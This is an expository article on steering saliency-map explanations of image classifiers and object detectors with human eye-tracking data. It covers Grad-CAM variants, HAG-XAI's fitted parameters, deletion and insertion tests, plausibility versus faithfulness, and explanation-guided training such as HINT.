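# Using human attention data to steer saliency explanations of neural networks: methods and effects on plausibility, faithfulness and trust

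## What saliency maps and human attention maps are, and how they are judged

A saliency map is a heatmap over an input, usually an image. Its brightness at each spot shows how much that part mattered to a neural network's output, according to a particular method. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make machine-learning models understandable to people, have used these maps for more than a decade. They apply them mostly to image classifiers, which name what is in a picture, and object detectors, which also mark where each object is.

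A human attention map is a heatmap like a saliency map, but it shows where people looked during a task, as recorded by an eye tracker. Several research groups have tried to make saliency maps brighter where people look, hoping that users will find the explanations easier to follow and to trust. Some change how the saliency map is computed, and others train the network itself on human data. What users gain from this depends on how both maps are produced and on several measures of quality that are easy to confuse.

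### From activation maps to Grad-CAM

Most of this work concerns convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer contains a set of kernels, which are small grids of numbers learned in training. *An Extensive Study of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how each kernel slides across the height and width of the image. At every position, the kernel multiplies its numbers by the values beneath it and adds up the products. These sums form an activation map, a grid with high values wherever the kernel's pattern occurs. Later layers do the same to the activation maps of earlier layers, so early kernels respond to things like edges and late ones to parts of objects. The end of the network turns the last activation maps into one score per class.

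A gradient measures how much that score would change if a single activation changed slightly and everything else were held fixed. If the gradient at some cell is 0.3, raising the activation there by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. Standard software computes these values for all cells in one backward pass through the network.

The best-known method that combines the two ingredients is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. It generalises an older method, CAM, that works only for networks of one simple design. In those networks the class score y is a weighted sum of the averages of the last activation maps:

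y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the activation in row i and column j of map k, Z is the number of cells in a map, and wₖ is a learned weight. The sums can be taken in either order, so the score also equals (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)]. The bracketed sum is the contribution of location (i, j) to the score, up to the constant 1/Z, and the saliency map is a picture of these values.

Most networks have further layers between the activation maps and the score, and so they have no ready-made weights wₖ. Grad-CAM puts gradients in their place. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of the last convolutional layer and averages it within each activation map:

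αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then multiplies each activation map by its weight, adds the maps cell by cell, and sets negative results to zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose there are only two activation maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with activations 2 and 1 gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. A cell with activations 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which becomes zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those cells probably belong to another class, such as a dog's head when the map is meant to explain the answer "cat". The resulting grid is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the widely used network VGG-16, and software stretches it to the size of the image. In a network of the simple CAM design, αₖ equals wₖ apart from a constant factor, but in any other network the result is an approximation.

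*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three activation maps of 80 cells each, in which the object's parts fill 15, 4 and 2 cells and every filled cell has a gradient of one. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient, here 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part appears less than a seventh as bright as the largest, though each of its cells matters just as much. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients, which keeps small parts and repeated objects visible. Masking methods don't use gradients. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's confidence in the class when given the masked image.

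Different methods can produce conflicting saliency maps for the same network and image, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 sources on evaluating explanations. A saliency map is an estimate that depends on choices about which layer to read, how to average and how much to smooth. HAG-XAI, the method that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, uses eye-tracking data to make some of these choices.

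### From eye movements to a human attention map

When people look at a picture, their eyes jump from point to point. Between these jumps, called saccades, the eyes stay relatively still for roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds. These pauses are called fixations. An eye tracker records only a stream of gaze positions, so software has to find the fixations, for instance by looking for gaze points that cluster in space and time. The rules for finding them vary. Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018) surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers for *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?* and found that definitions of the two terms varied widely, with no evident relation to the respondents' background or experience.

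To turn fixations into a heatmap, researchers mark each fixation as a dot on an empty grid, then blur the grid with a Gaussian filter, so that each dot spreads into a smooth round spot and overlapping spots add up (*SID4VAM*, 2019). The filter's standard deviation is usually one degree of visual angle, about a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. According to Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), this width is used because it is roughly the size of the fovea, the part of the retina that sees sharply, and because it allows for the eye tracker's measurement error.

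In their benchmark, one degree is about 35 pixels, so a fixation still counts for 61% of its peak value 35 pixels from its centre and 14% at 70 pixels. The blur also compensates for limited data. Thirty-nine observers saw each picture for two seconds, which typically yields four to six fixations per person, so about 150 to 230 fixations represent where people in general would look.

Liu and colleagues follow the one-degree convention, which came to 21 pixels in their classification data and 30 in their driving scenes. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) instead uses a quarter of a degree, and Bylinskii and colleagues warn that the width can change similarity scores considerably. The map also depends on the task, because people searching a street for vehicles move their eyes differently from people viewing it without instructions. An image therefore has no single human attention map. A fixation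 is also good but imperfect evidence of what information a person used.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, or how well it fits what they expect. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity or correctness, is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output. Eye-tracking studies usually measure plausibility as the similarity between the saliency map and a human attention map, often using a correlation across pixels. Viewer ratings are the other common measure. Researchers disagree over whether explanations should aim for plausibility at all.

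An example from Petsiuk and colleagues shows how a saliency map's plausibility can differ from its faithfulness. A network may learn to detect cows by the grass they usually stand on. For a photograph of a cow in a meadow, a faithful map of this network would highlight the grass, which looks wrong to a person. A map that highlighted the cow would look right but misrepresent what the network relies on, and a user who believed it would expect the network to recognise a cow on a beach.

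Selvaraju and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network reached only 82% accuracy on new test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which exposed a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test rose to 90%. The maps were useful because viewers thought that faces and hair should not determine the label. Yet people tend to look at faces, so the same maps might well have scored high when compared with eye-tracking data. Similarity to gaze and agreement with what people consider a good reason are both called plausibility, and here they could conflict.

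Inspecting a map is not enough to tell whether it is faithful. An odd-looking map may come from a bad explanation method applied to a sound network, or from a good method applied to a flawed network. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) stress this ambiguity in their review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They found that one in three of the reviewed papers that introduced an explanation method supported it only with anecdotal examples. A sensible-looking map may also be unfaithful. The review cites a finding that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that has no connection with the network.

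### The deletion and insertion tests

No record exists of a network's true reasons to compare a saliency map with, so researchers change the image and measure how the output changes. In the original Grad-CAM study, Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch at a time in each of 2,510 images, measured how much the score changed, and compared the results with the saliency map. The rank correlation was 0.254, which was higher than for the rival methods (guided backpropagation, a finer-grained gradient method, reached 0.168) but far below a perfect correlation of 1.

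Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that are now common. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least salient according to the map, and records the network's confidence in the class after each step. If the map correctly identifies what the network relies on, confidence falls early. The insertion test starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map makes confidence rise early. Both tests use the area under the confidence curve as the score.

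Here is the deletion test on the cow photograph, with invented numbers for a network that relies on grass:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, map bright on grass | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Confidence, map bright on cow | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.24 for the grass map and 0.51 for the cow map. A smaller area is better in the deletion test, so the grass map scores better, though almost any viewer would prefer the cow map. In the insertion test, a larger area is better.

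Papers report this differently. Liu and colleagues record the drop in confidence instead of the confidence that remains, so the same two curves score 0.66 and 0.39, and a higher deletion score is better. For object detectors, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) replaces class confidence with the similarity between the original detection and the detector's output for the partly hidden image.

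These tests must replace removed pixels with something, and the replacement can mislead the network. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a network may classify an oval patch restored onto a plain canvas as a balloon, so they insert onto a blurred image and use a constant colour only for deletion. Liu and colleagues fill deleted areas with random colours and insert onto black, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. Dembinsky and colleagues caution that redundancy is also a problem, because a network that can recognise a cow from either the grass or the horns may stay confident when one of them is removed.

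A map's shape also affects its deletion and insertion scores. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), maps that mark important regions sharply score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion. Human attention maps are smooth by construction, so a saliency map that imitates them may gain on insertion partly because it is smoother, whether or not it better reflects what the network used.

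### Stated and warranted trust

Researchers usually measure trust, the other benefit they hope for, as stated trust, which is what users report on a questionnaire or rating scale. Selvaraju and colleagues had 54 crowd workers compare VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on images that both had classified correctly. The workers saw only the predicted label and a map from each network, and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2. The average rating was 1.00 in favour of VGG-16 with guided backpropagation, and 1.27 with a combination of that method and Grad-CAM. Because VGG-16 was the more accurate network, these ratings give some indication of whether workers trusted the right one, which asking how far they trust a single network would not.

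Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted when it is caused by the model's ability to do its job. In their example of unwarranted trust, users trust a system because its interface looks professional, and would keep trusting it even if the model stopped working. Asking people whether they trust the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of trust, so the paper proposes measuring trust before and after making the model better or worse. In practice, warranted trust is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong.

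If a more human-looking heatmap raises users' ratings as much for a damaged network as for a sound one, it gives them confidence in the damaged network and hides a sign that something is wrong. Human gaze data could also help, if it corrects a flaw in how the map was calculated and the new map describes the network better. An explanation could even improve users' decisions without describing the model's reasoning, as Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate with an invented system that explains a text model by highlighting words. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who judge the model by how sensible the highlights look would make better decisions with this system, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Better decisions would show that such a map is useful, but its faithfulness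 would still need separate evidence.

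## Adjusting the explanation of a finished model to match eye-tracking data

HAG-XAI is a post-hoc method that changes how the saliency map is calculated but leaves the network and its outputs unchanged. Liu and colleagues wanted it to work for object detectors as well as image classifiers, partly because automated driving relies on detectors. Grad-CAM works poorly for detectors, so they first developed a variant called FullGrad-CAM. HAG-XAI adds eight adjustable parameters to this variant, all fitted to eye-tracking data.

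### From Grad-CAM to FullGrad-CAM

A detector outputs a list of objects, each with a box and a class probability. An explanation of one car on the list should show what led the network to report that car and not the one parked behind it. The gradient of the car's probability tends to be large only in cells near the car, so it contains much of this information. Grad-CAM loses it by averaging the gradient into one weight per activation map, so a map that responds to wheels highlights every wheel in the image. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) shows a Grad-CAM map for one detected person that highlights the other people too.

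FullGrad-CAM leaves out the averaging. For detected object m, with class probability yₘ, it multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell, adds up the products over all activation maps, and sets negative totals to zero:

Lₘ(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ ∂yₘ/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j))

FullGrad-CAM then rescales each object's map to run from 0 to 1 and adds the maps together to give one map for the whole scene. FullGrad-CAM++ differs only in setting negative gradients to zero before the multiplication.

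A made-up example with one activation map and five cells in a row shows the difference from Grad-CAM:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| FullGrad-CAM | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients 1 and −1 average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives the activation map no weight and the result is blank. FullGrad-CAM keeps the second cell. FullGrad-CAM++ produces the same result here, but the two methods differ when activation maps overlap. If a cell has a product of 3 in one map and −2 in another because of a negative gradient, FullGrad-CAM shows 1 and FullGrad-CAM++ shows 3.

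Draelos and Carin (2020) had already proposed the cell-by-cell product for a single output, under the name HiResCAM, in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They proved that if a network ends in one fully connected layer, the product equals the cell's contribution to the class score. In such a network, the score is a weighted sum of all the cells in all the activation maps, plus a constant. The gradient at a cell is that cell's weight, so gradient times activation is the cell's term in the sum, and its sign shows whether the cell raised or lowered the score. If the example came from such a network, the second cell would have added 2 to the score and the third would have subtracted 4. The proof doesn't extend to networks with several layers after the activation maps, such as the detector Faster R-CNN.

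Draelos and Carin also asked 42 crowd workers to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM maps bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object. The network ended in one fully connected layer, so the HiResCAM maps were exact and the Grad-CAM maps were not. A less accurate map can therefore look better to people even when nobody has fitted it to human data.

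Their analysis also implies that Grad-CAM and the cell-by-cell product give identical results for many classifiers, including the ResNet family. These networks have the simple CAM design, with an averaging step just before the last layer, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a map and there is no spatial detail to lose. Liu and colleagues therefore use the FullGrad methods only for detectors.

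ODAM, which appeared at about the same time as HAG-XAI and shares an author with it, is a similar method that uses no human data. Zhao and Chan start from the same product but find the raw gradients noisy, so they blur them first. They set the size of the blur from the size of the predicted object and keep a separate map for each object. ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per explanation, while D-RISE, which extends RISE's random masking to detectors, takes about three minutes per image with 5,000 masks. Noise was therefore already a technical reason to blur a detector's gradients, and HAG-XAI adds the use of human gaze data to set the amount of blur.

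### The formula, step by step

Liu and colleagues swap the meanings of α and β between their prose and their main equation, so the symbols below are new.

The first ingredient is a scaling function that treats positive and negative numbers differently:

φ(x) = p · max(x, 0) + n · min(x, 0)

With p = 1 and n = 1, the function changes nothing. With n = 0 it removes negative values, and with n = −1 it makes them positive. HAG-XAI has one such function for gradients, with parameters g₊ and g₋, and one for activations, with parameters a₊ and a₋.

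The second ingredient is a Gaussian blur. A cell at distance d from the centre of the blur gets the weight B · exp(−d²/2v), where B sets the height and v, the variance, sets the width. HAG-XAI blurs the scaled gradients and later blurs the finished map. The whole formula is:

S = blur₂[ Σₘ norm( max(0, Σₖ blur₁[φ_g(∂yₘ/∂Aₖ)] · φ_a(Aₖ)) ) ]

From the inside outwards, it scales the gradient of one object's probability and blurs the result. It multiplies this cell by cell with the scaled activations, sums over the activation maps and sets negative totals to zero. Then it normalises the object's map, adds up the maps of all objects, and blurs the sum. Only these eight numbers are free:

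| Parameter | Role | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| g₊ | multiplies positive gradients | 1 |
| g₋ | multiplies negative gradients | 0 |
| a₊ | multiplies positive activations | 1 |
| a₋ | multiplies negative activations | 1 |
| B₁ | height of the gradient blur | 1 |
| v₁ | variance of the gradient blur | 3 for detectors, 1 for classifiers |
| B₂ | height of the final blur | 1 |
| v₂ | variance of the final blur | 3 for detectors, 1 for classifiers |

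At these starting values the formula amounts to FullGrad-CAM++ with a moderate blur in two places and a different normalisation.

Blurring the gradients can brighten only places where the network was active, whereas blurring the final map spreads brightness to whatever lies nearby. Take the example again with negative gradients removed, which leaves gradients of 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and use a simple blur that gives each neighbour half weight. Blurring the gradients produces 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, and multiplying by the activations gives a map of 0, 2, 2, 0, 0. The third cell is now as bright as the second, although its original gradient was negative. The first cell stays dark because the network had no activation there. Blurring only at the end gives a map of 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, which brightens the first cell too.

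Liu and colleagues justify the gradient blur as a way to collect information over a neighbourhood. The final blur is meant to account for people and networks taking in different-sized areas at once, and for the eye tracker's measurement noise. The noise justification is more awkward, because tracker noise is worth including when predicting a human attention map but not when describing a network.

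The normalisation raises a similar difficulty. HAG-XAI divides each object's map by its own total, so every object contributes the same total saliency. A distant car that covers 4 cells evenly gets 0.25 per cell, while a nearby lorry that covers 40 gets 0.025. Liu and colleagues chose this because people searching a scene tended to attend more to small objects than to large ones. The step therefore builds a human tendency into the explanation by hand. It also removes any difference in strength between the objects' maps, including differences that came from the network. The formula omits this step for classifiers, which have one output to explain per image.

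To fit the parameters, Liu and colleagues minimise a loss that compares the saliency map S with the human attention map H:

loss = (1 − r) + (1/N) Σ (S − H)²

Here r is the Pearson correlation between the two maps, and N is the number of pixels. Correlation ignores overall brightness and contrast, so the squared difference constrains them. The loss does not include any measure of the network's behaviour, such as a deletion test, an insertion test, or a penalty for highlighting an area that the network did not use. Any change in faithfulness during the fitting is therefore a side effect.

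There are only eight parameters, and for a detector only five quantities affect the result. Dividing each object's map by its total cancels any factor that applies to the whole map, so doubling all the gradients, all the activations or the height of the first blur has no effect. The five remaining quantities are the ratio of g₋ to g₊, the ratio of a₋ to a₊, the two widths and an overall brightness.

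### The images, the viewers and the networks

The classification data consist of 144 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with eight from each of 18 everyday classes such as lion, lemon, harp and umbrella. Liu and colleagues added white borders to make each image 520 by 400 pixels. They used two standard classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, which label 90.97% and 88.89% of these images correctly.

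The gaze data came from an earlier experiment by the same research group, which had two tasks. In the classification task, people fixated a cross at the upper left of the screen, an image appeared on the right, and they named its class aloud as fast as they could. The image vanished as soon as they spoke. In the explanation task, people saw the image with its label and typed an explanation of why the label fitted, as if for a young child. Because they could look at the image for as long as they were typing, they had reason to inspect many more features. Each image therefore has two human attention maps, one from each task, and Liu and colleagues fitted HAG-XAI to each separately.

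The 21-pixel blur used for these maps covers about half a degree of visual angle, not the one degree that Liu and colleagues state, because the 520-pixel side of the image spanned 12.32 degrees. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, a related project on the same photographs, also give half a degree for 21 pixels. The classification maps are therefore sharper than the description implies, and the usual one-degree convention holds only for the driving scenes.

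For detection, Liu and colleagues trained two detectors from scratch on 69,400 driving images from BDD-100K to find cars, trucks, buses, persons and riders. Yolo-v5s is a single-stage detector, which predicts boxes and classes in one step. Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies each region (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025, *Explaining What Machines See*). On average, Yolo-v5s found 75.8% of the objects and Faster R-CNN found 76.3%.

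The researchers drew two sets of 160 images from those kept back from training. Forty-nine people viewed set A and 27 viewed set B. In each trial, a cross appeared in the middle of the screen, followed by a street scene in which people looked for vehicles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection*, an earlier conference paper on Yolo-v5s alone, that people also tried to remember where the vehicles were. They pressed the space bar when they thought they had found them all, then clicked on the remembered positions on a blank screen. The viewers searched only for vehicles, although the detectors had also learned to find persons and riders, so there is little reason to expect the viewers' attention maps to highlight a pedestrian, even one that was important to the network.

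Liu and colleagues fitted the parameters by five-fold cross-validation. They split the images into five parts and tested on each part after fitting on the other four. For classifiers, they report the average over the five tests. For detectors, they cross-validated within set A, then applied all five fitted versions to set B, which they had not used for fitting. The fitting converged after about 100 iterations. With so few parameters and 128 training images, there is little danger of overfitting, and similarity to gaze was nearly the same on set B as on set A.

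They also reused the fitted detector parameters without change on 5,000 images from MS-COCO, which covers 80 classes of everyday objects. This required resizing the activation and gradient grids to match those of the driving images, because the blur widths are measured in grid cells. A fitted blur is therefore specific to a particular network, layer and image size.

### What the fitted blurs did

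The fitting produced a wide gradient blur and almost no final blur for Yolo-v5s, and the reverse for Faster R-CNN.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the layers from which they took the gradients. In Yolo-v5s they used the last convolutional layer of the whole model, where the gradient for one detection covers only a few cells. A wide blur spreads the values in those cells across the object. In Faster R-CNN they used the last convolutional layer of the backbone, the part that processes the whole image before later layers process separate regions. Gradients there already cover a large area, but they form a grid-like pattern because a later step divides every proposed region into a 7 by 7 grid. The final blur smooths this pattern away.

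This is the most favourable evidence for HAG-XAI's approach. The grid reflects how one layer passes gradients back, not that alternate strips of a car matter more to the detector, so removing it could well make the map a better description of the network. However, eye-tracking data may not be needed to discover this, since almost any smooth target would penalise a grid.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Yolo-v5s needed no final blur because its activations already matched human attention. A simpler explanation is that the gradient had already been blurred widely. Once the gradient has spread over the object, the map mostly follows the activations in that area, and a final blur has little left to smooth.

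Like Yolo-v5s, the classifiers had a wide gradient blur and no useful final blur. This is puzzling because Liu and colleagues read both classifiers at the layer just before the averaging step, where, by Draelos and Carin's argument, the gradient is the same in every cell of an activation map. Blurring a constant grid changes it only at the border, where the blur extends past the edge. If the software counts the missing cells as zeros, as convolution software commonly does by default, the values at the border come out lower. A uniform blur of 9 by 9 cells, the size used for classifiers, would then leave a corner cell with 25/81 of the value in the middle, or 31%.

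So for these two networks the gradient blur may have worked mostly by dimming the edges of the map. In effect, it would add a centre prior, a fixed pattern that is brightest in the middle and carries no information about the model. This would fit the human data well because the objects sit towards the middle and some images have blank white borders. This is an inference from the formula, not a result Liu and colleagues report, but blurring with a method that corrects for the border would be an easy way to check it.

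### Negative evidence that became positive

The other main result Liu and colleagues report is that negative gradients helped to match human attention in both the detectors and the classifiers. They started g₋ at zero, which discards negative gradients. In both detectors, fitting pushed it below zero, so negative gradients counted as positive.

The activations followed the same pattern in Yolo-v5s, whose last layer scales negative values to a tenth of their size. In Faster R-CNN, the layer has no negative activations, so a₋ has no effect and its fitted value is meaningless.

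In the five-cell example, setting g₋ to −1 turns the gradients into 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and the map into 0, 2, 4, 0, 0. Grad-CAM left the row blank and FullGrad-CAM showed only the second cell. The third cell is now the brightest, and it lowered the score by more than the second cell raised it. No negative totals remain, so the step that sets them to zero no longer has any effect.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the negative parts "also play an important role in explanation" as counterfactual information, meaning information about what would have changed the output. The third cell, for example, mattered because the score would have been 4 higher without its activation. Ignoring the sign is reasonable if a saliency map is supposed to show how much each part mattered, regardless of whether it raised or lowered the score.

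Most people who look at a heatmap labelled "car", however, will probably assume that the bright parts are the reasons for saying "car". When Selvaraju and colleagues left the negative values in Grad-CAM, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well. Suppose a detector calls a pickup a car, even though the pickup's open cargo bed lowers the probability of "car" and raises that of "truck". A map that ignores whether each area raises or lowers the car probability could make the bed the brightest area. An engineer investigating the mistake would conclude that the network took the bed for part of a car, when the bed was the main evidence against that answer.

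Ignoring signs also makes the maps less specific to a class. In a two-class network where everything that raises the score for "cat" lowers the score for "dog" by the same amount, the gradients for the two classes differ only in sign. With g₊ = 1 and g₋ = −1, the maps for "cat" and "dog" are then identical. Real networks have more classes and the fitted values need not be exactly −1, so the effect will be weaker, but the maps will still be less class-specific.

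The fitted value is also doubtful as evidence about explanation. The loss rewards brightness wherever people looked, and people looked at the objects. Evidence against a class often lies on the object too, because the object has more features for the network to respond to than an empty stretch of road does. Turning negative gradients positive fills in the rest of the object and makes the map look more like a human attention map, so the fitting would favour a negative g₋ even if counterfactual information were useless. The effect may also be small in practice, because the blur mattered most when Liu and colleagues removed components of HAG-XAI one at a time.

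Showing the negative evidence in a second colour would keep it and avoid the confusion. Eye-tracking data can't help with this, because a fixation on the cargo bed shows that someone looked there but not whether the bed made them more or less inclined to say "car". A method that learns only from human attention maps therefore can't learn that the distinction between evidence for and against a class is worth keeping.

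### Eight parameters and a network that predicts gaze

HAG-XAI's small size limits how far human data can override the model, as a comparison with a much larger system shows. Yang and colleagues built the larger system, the human saliency imitator (HSI), to predict where people would look when explaining an image's label, so that they could compare saliency maps with human-like maps without running new eye-tracking experiments.

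In a pilot study by Yang and colleagues, 20 people viewed 160 images freely and then again while explaining the labels, and their eye movements differed clearly between the two tasks. In the main study, 62 people did the explanation task, and two data scientists rated their written explanations. People whose eyes explored more features tended to write better explanations (a correlation of 0.48, controlling for skill in English). Yang and colleagues then used only the fixations of the more exploratory group as their target. Because this group tended to explain well, its attention is arguably a better model for an explanation than the attention of all participants.

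HSI is a deep network that processes the image and the label with CLIP, a model trained by other researchers on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and passes the result to further layers that produce the map. Because 160 images are too few to train such a network, Yang and colleagues first trained it on the 10,000 training images of SALICON, a collection of human attention maps from free viewing. Those maps aren't tied to labels, so the researchers approximated label-specific maps by keeping only the fixations inside the outline of one object. After HSI was trained further on the researchers' own data, its maps had an average correlation of 0.88 with human attention maps for new images, compared with 0.73 without that further training.

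HSI gets its high score without access to the classifier that a saliency map is supposed to explain. Its map for a photograph of a lemon would be the same whether the classifier was excellent, relied on a shortcut, or had random weights. This is fine for a benchmark, which is how Yang and colleagues use HSI. As an explanation, the same map would be highly plausible but contain no information about the classifier.

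HAG-XAI can't go that far, because it can't recognise a lemon and any bright area in its maps has to start from the network's own activations and gradients. It also has only eight parameters, so researchers could see what the fitting did and found the reversed signs. The same change could easily have gone unnoticed in a network with millions of parameters. But having few parameters doesn't make a map faithful. In the five-cell example, changing one number made the strongest evidence against the output look like the strongest evidence for it.

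Liu and colleagues also propose using HAG-XAI to simulate human attention maps for detection, as Yang and colleagues do with HSI. They single out the combination with Faster R-CNN as promising, and note that the network's design limits how human-like the maps can be. This use conflicts with explaining the detector, because a good imitation of human gaze should depend as little as possible on a particular detector's quirks, which an explanation ought to reveal. Their 2024 journal version keeps the same method and adds comparisons with masking methods and a study of user trust.

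*FovEx* (2024), a later post-hoc explanation method, uses human vision in another way. It generates artificial fixation points from the image and the model, places a Gaussian spot on each, and adds up the spots. Researchers turn real fixations into human attention maps in the same way, so the result necessarily has the smooth look of gaze data. The method weights all spots equally because other weightings did not improve results on a validation set.

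*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses gaze data only for evaluation. It compares human attention maps with saliency maps from convolutional networks and two newer designs, vision transformers and Mamba models. It also measures how well the models agree with one another. The advantage of keeping gaze out of the fitting is that a high similarity score is a finding about the model and the explanation method, whereas HAG-XAI optimises for that similarity.

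*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) changes the model rather than its explanation. It uses SALICON fixations to retrain the attention layers of a vision transformer, about 28 million of its 86 million parameters, so that the network's internal attention moves towards where people look.

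## Training the model itself to look where people look

Explanation-guided training changes the network and leaves the formula for the map alone. For some or all of the training images, researchers supply a human map of the regions that people looked at or marked. They then add a penalty that grows as the network's own map departs from the human one. The general form of the training loss is:

total loss = L(f(x), y) + λ · D(E(f, x), H)

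The first term is the ordinary task loss, which is large when the network's output f(x) for image x is far from the correct answer y. In the second term, E(f, x) is the network's saliency or attention map for that image, H is the human map, and D measures how far apart they are. The weight λ sets how much the human map counts relative to the correct answer, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Images without a human map contribute only the first term. The finished network takes only the image as input, so its users don't need an eye tracker.

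HAG-XAI changes how the map describes the network but leaves the network itself unchanged. Explanation-guided training adjusts the network's own weights, often many millions of them. If a network that recognised cows by the grass around them learns to rely on the cow, a map that highlights the cow becomes faithful as well as plausible. But the loss only requires the map to match human attention, so a network can also satisfy it by continuing to rely on the grass while its map shifts to the cow.

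How easily this happens depends on the kind of map. Some methods train attention weights, which a network uses to average its information about different regions. Suppose a network that answers questions about pictures gives the cow a weight of 0.9 and the grass 0.1. If the later layers ignore the resulting average and use only the wording of the question, the weights could take any values without changing the answer. Other methods train gradients, which depend on every layer up to the output but measure only the effect of small changes. If the network's response to grass levels off when a picture contains plenty of it, the gradient for grass is close to zero, even though removing all the grass would change the answer.

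Greater similarity to human attention maps after training shows that the training changed the network's saliency maps as intended. Tests that change the image, such as the deletion test, are needed to determine whether the network now relies on different regions.

### HINT and the neural harmonizer

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) addresses visual question answering, in which a network answers a question about a picture. Such networks often give the usual answer whatever the picture shows, for example "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas. The paper's method, Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), uses human attention maps for 40,554 image-question pairs, about 6% of the dataset. The maps come from an earlier experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer the question, so the training target records what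 people chose to sharpen, not their gaze.

The network works with rectangular regions that an object detector proposes. HINT compares the average brightness of the human map inside a region with the average outside it, and divides the inside value by the sum of the two. A region with 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside scores 0.75. For the network's side, HINT adds up the gradients of the correct answer's score over the features of each region. The two sets of scores have different scales, so HINT compares only their order. Here is an invented example for a question about bananas:

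| Region | Human score | Network importance |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Market stall | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Floor | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Every pair in the wrong order adds the difference between its two network importances to the loss. The network ranks the bananas below the stall, which adds 0.3, and below the floor, which adds 0.1. The stall and the floor are in the right order and add nothing, so the total is 0.4. Training reduces this total together with the task loss, which has a weight of 10. Because the importances are gradients, each update requires the gradient of a gradient.

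Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test. For example, the usual answer to questions about sports might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. HINT raised accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73% on VQA-CP and from 62.85% to 63.38% on the ordinary version of the dataset. Most of the VQA-CP gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.21% to 67.27%. Accuracy fell slightly on counting questions and rose about three points on the remaining questions. A rival method that used no human maps reached 65.49% on the yes/no questions, so much of HINT's gain may come from correcting a learned tendency to answer "yes" or "no". Later researchers obtained similar gains with random regions in place of the human ones.

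The paper's most useful result for later work is that accuracy on VQA-CP stayed at 39.37% when Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same ranking loss to the network's attention weights. They then hid regions one at a time and recorded how much the score of the predicted answer changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.10 for attention weights and 0.48 for gradients, so the attention weights reflected little of what the network used. This supports the choice of gradients, but the paper gives only one figure for each kind of map and doesn't compare the gradients' faithfulness before and after HINT training. The gradients' similarity to human maps on new images rose from −0.09 to 0.18 after training, which is still weak.

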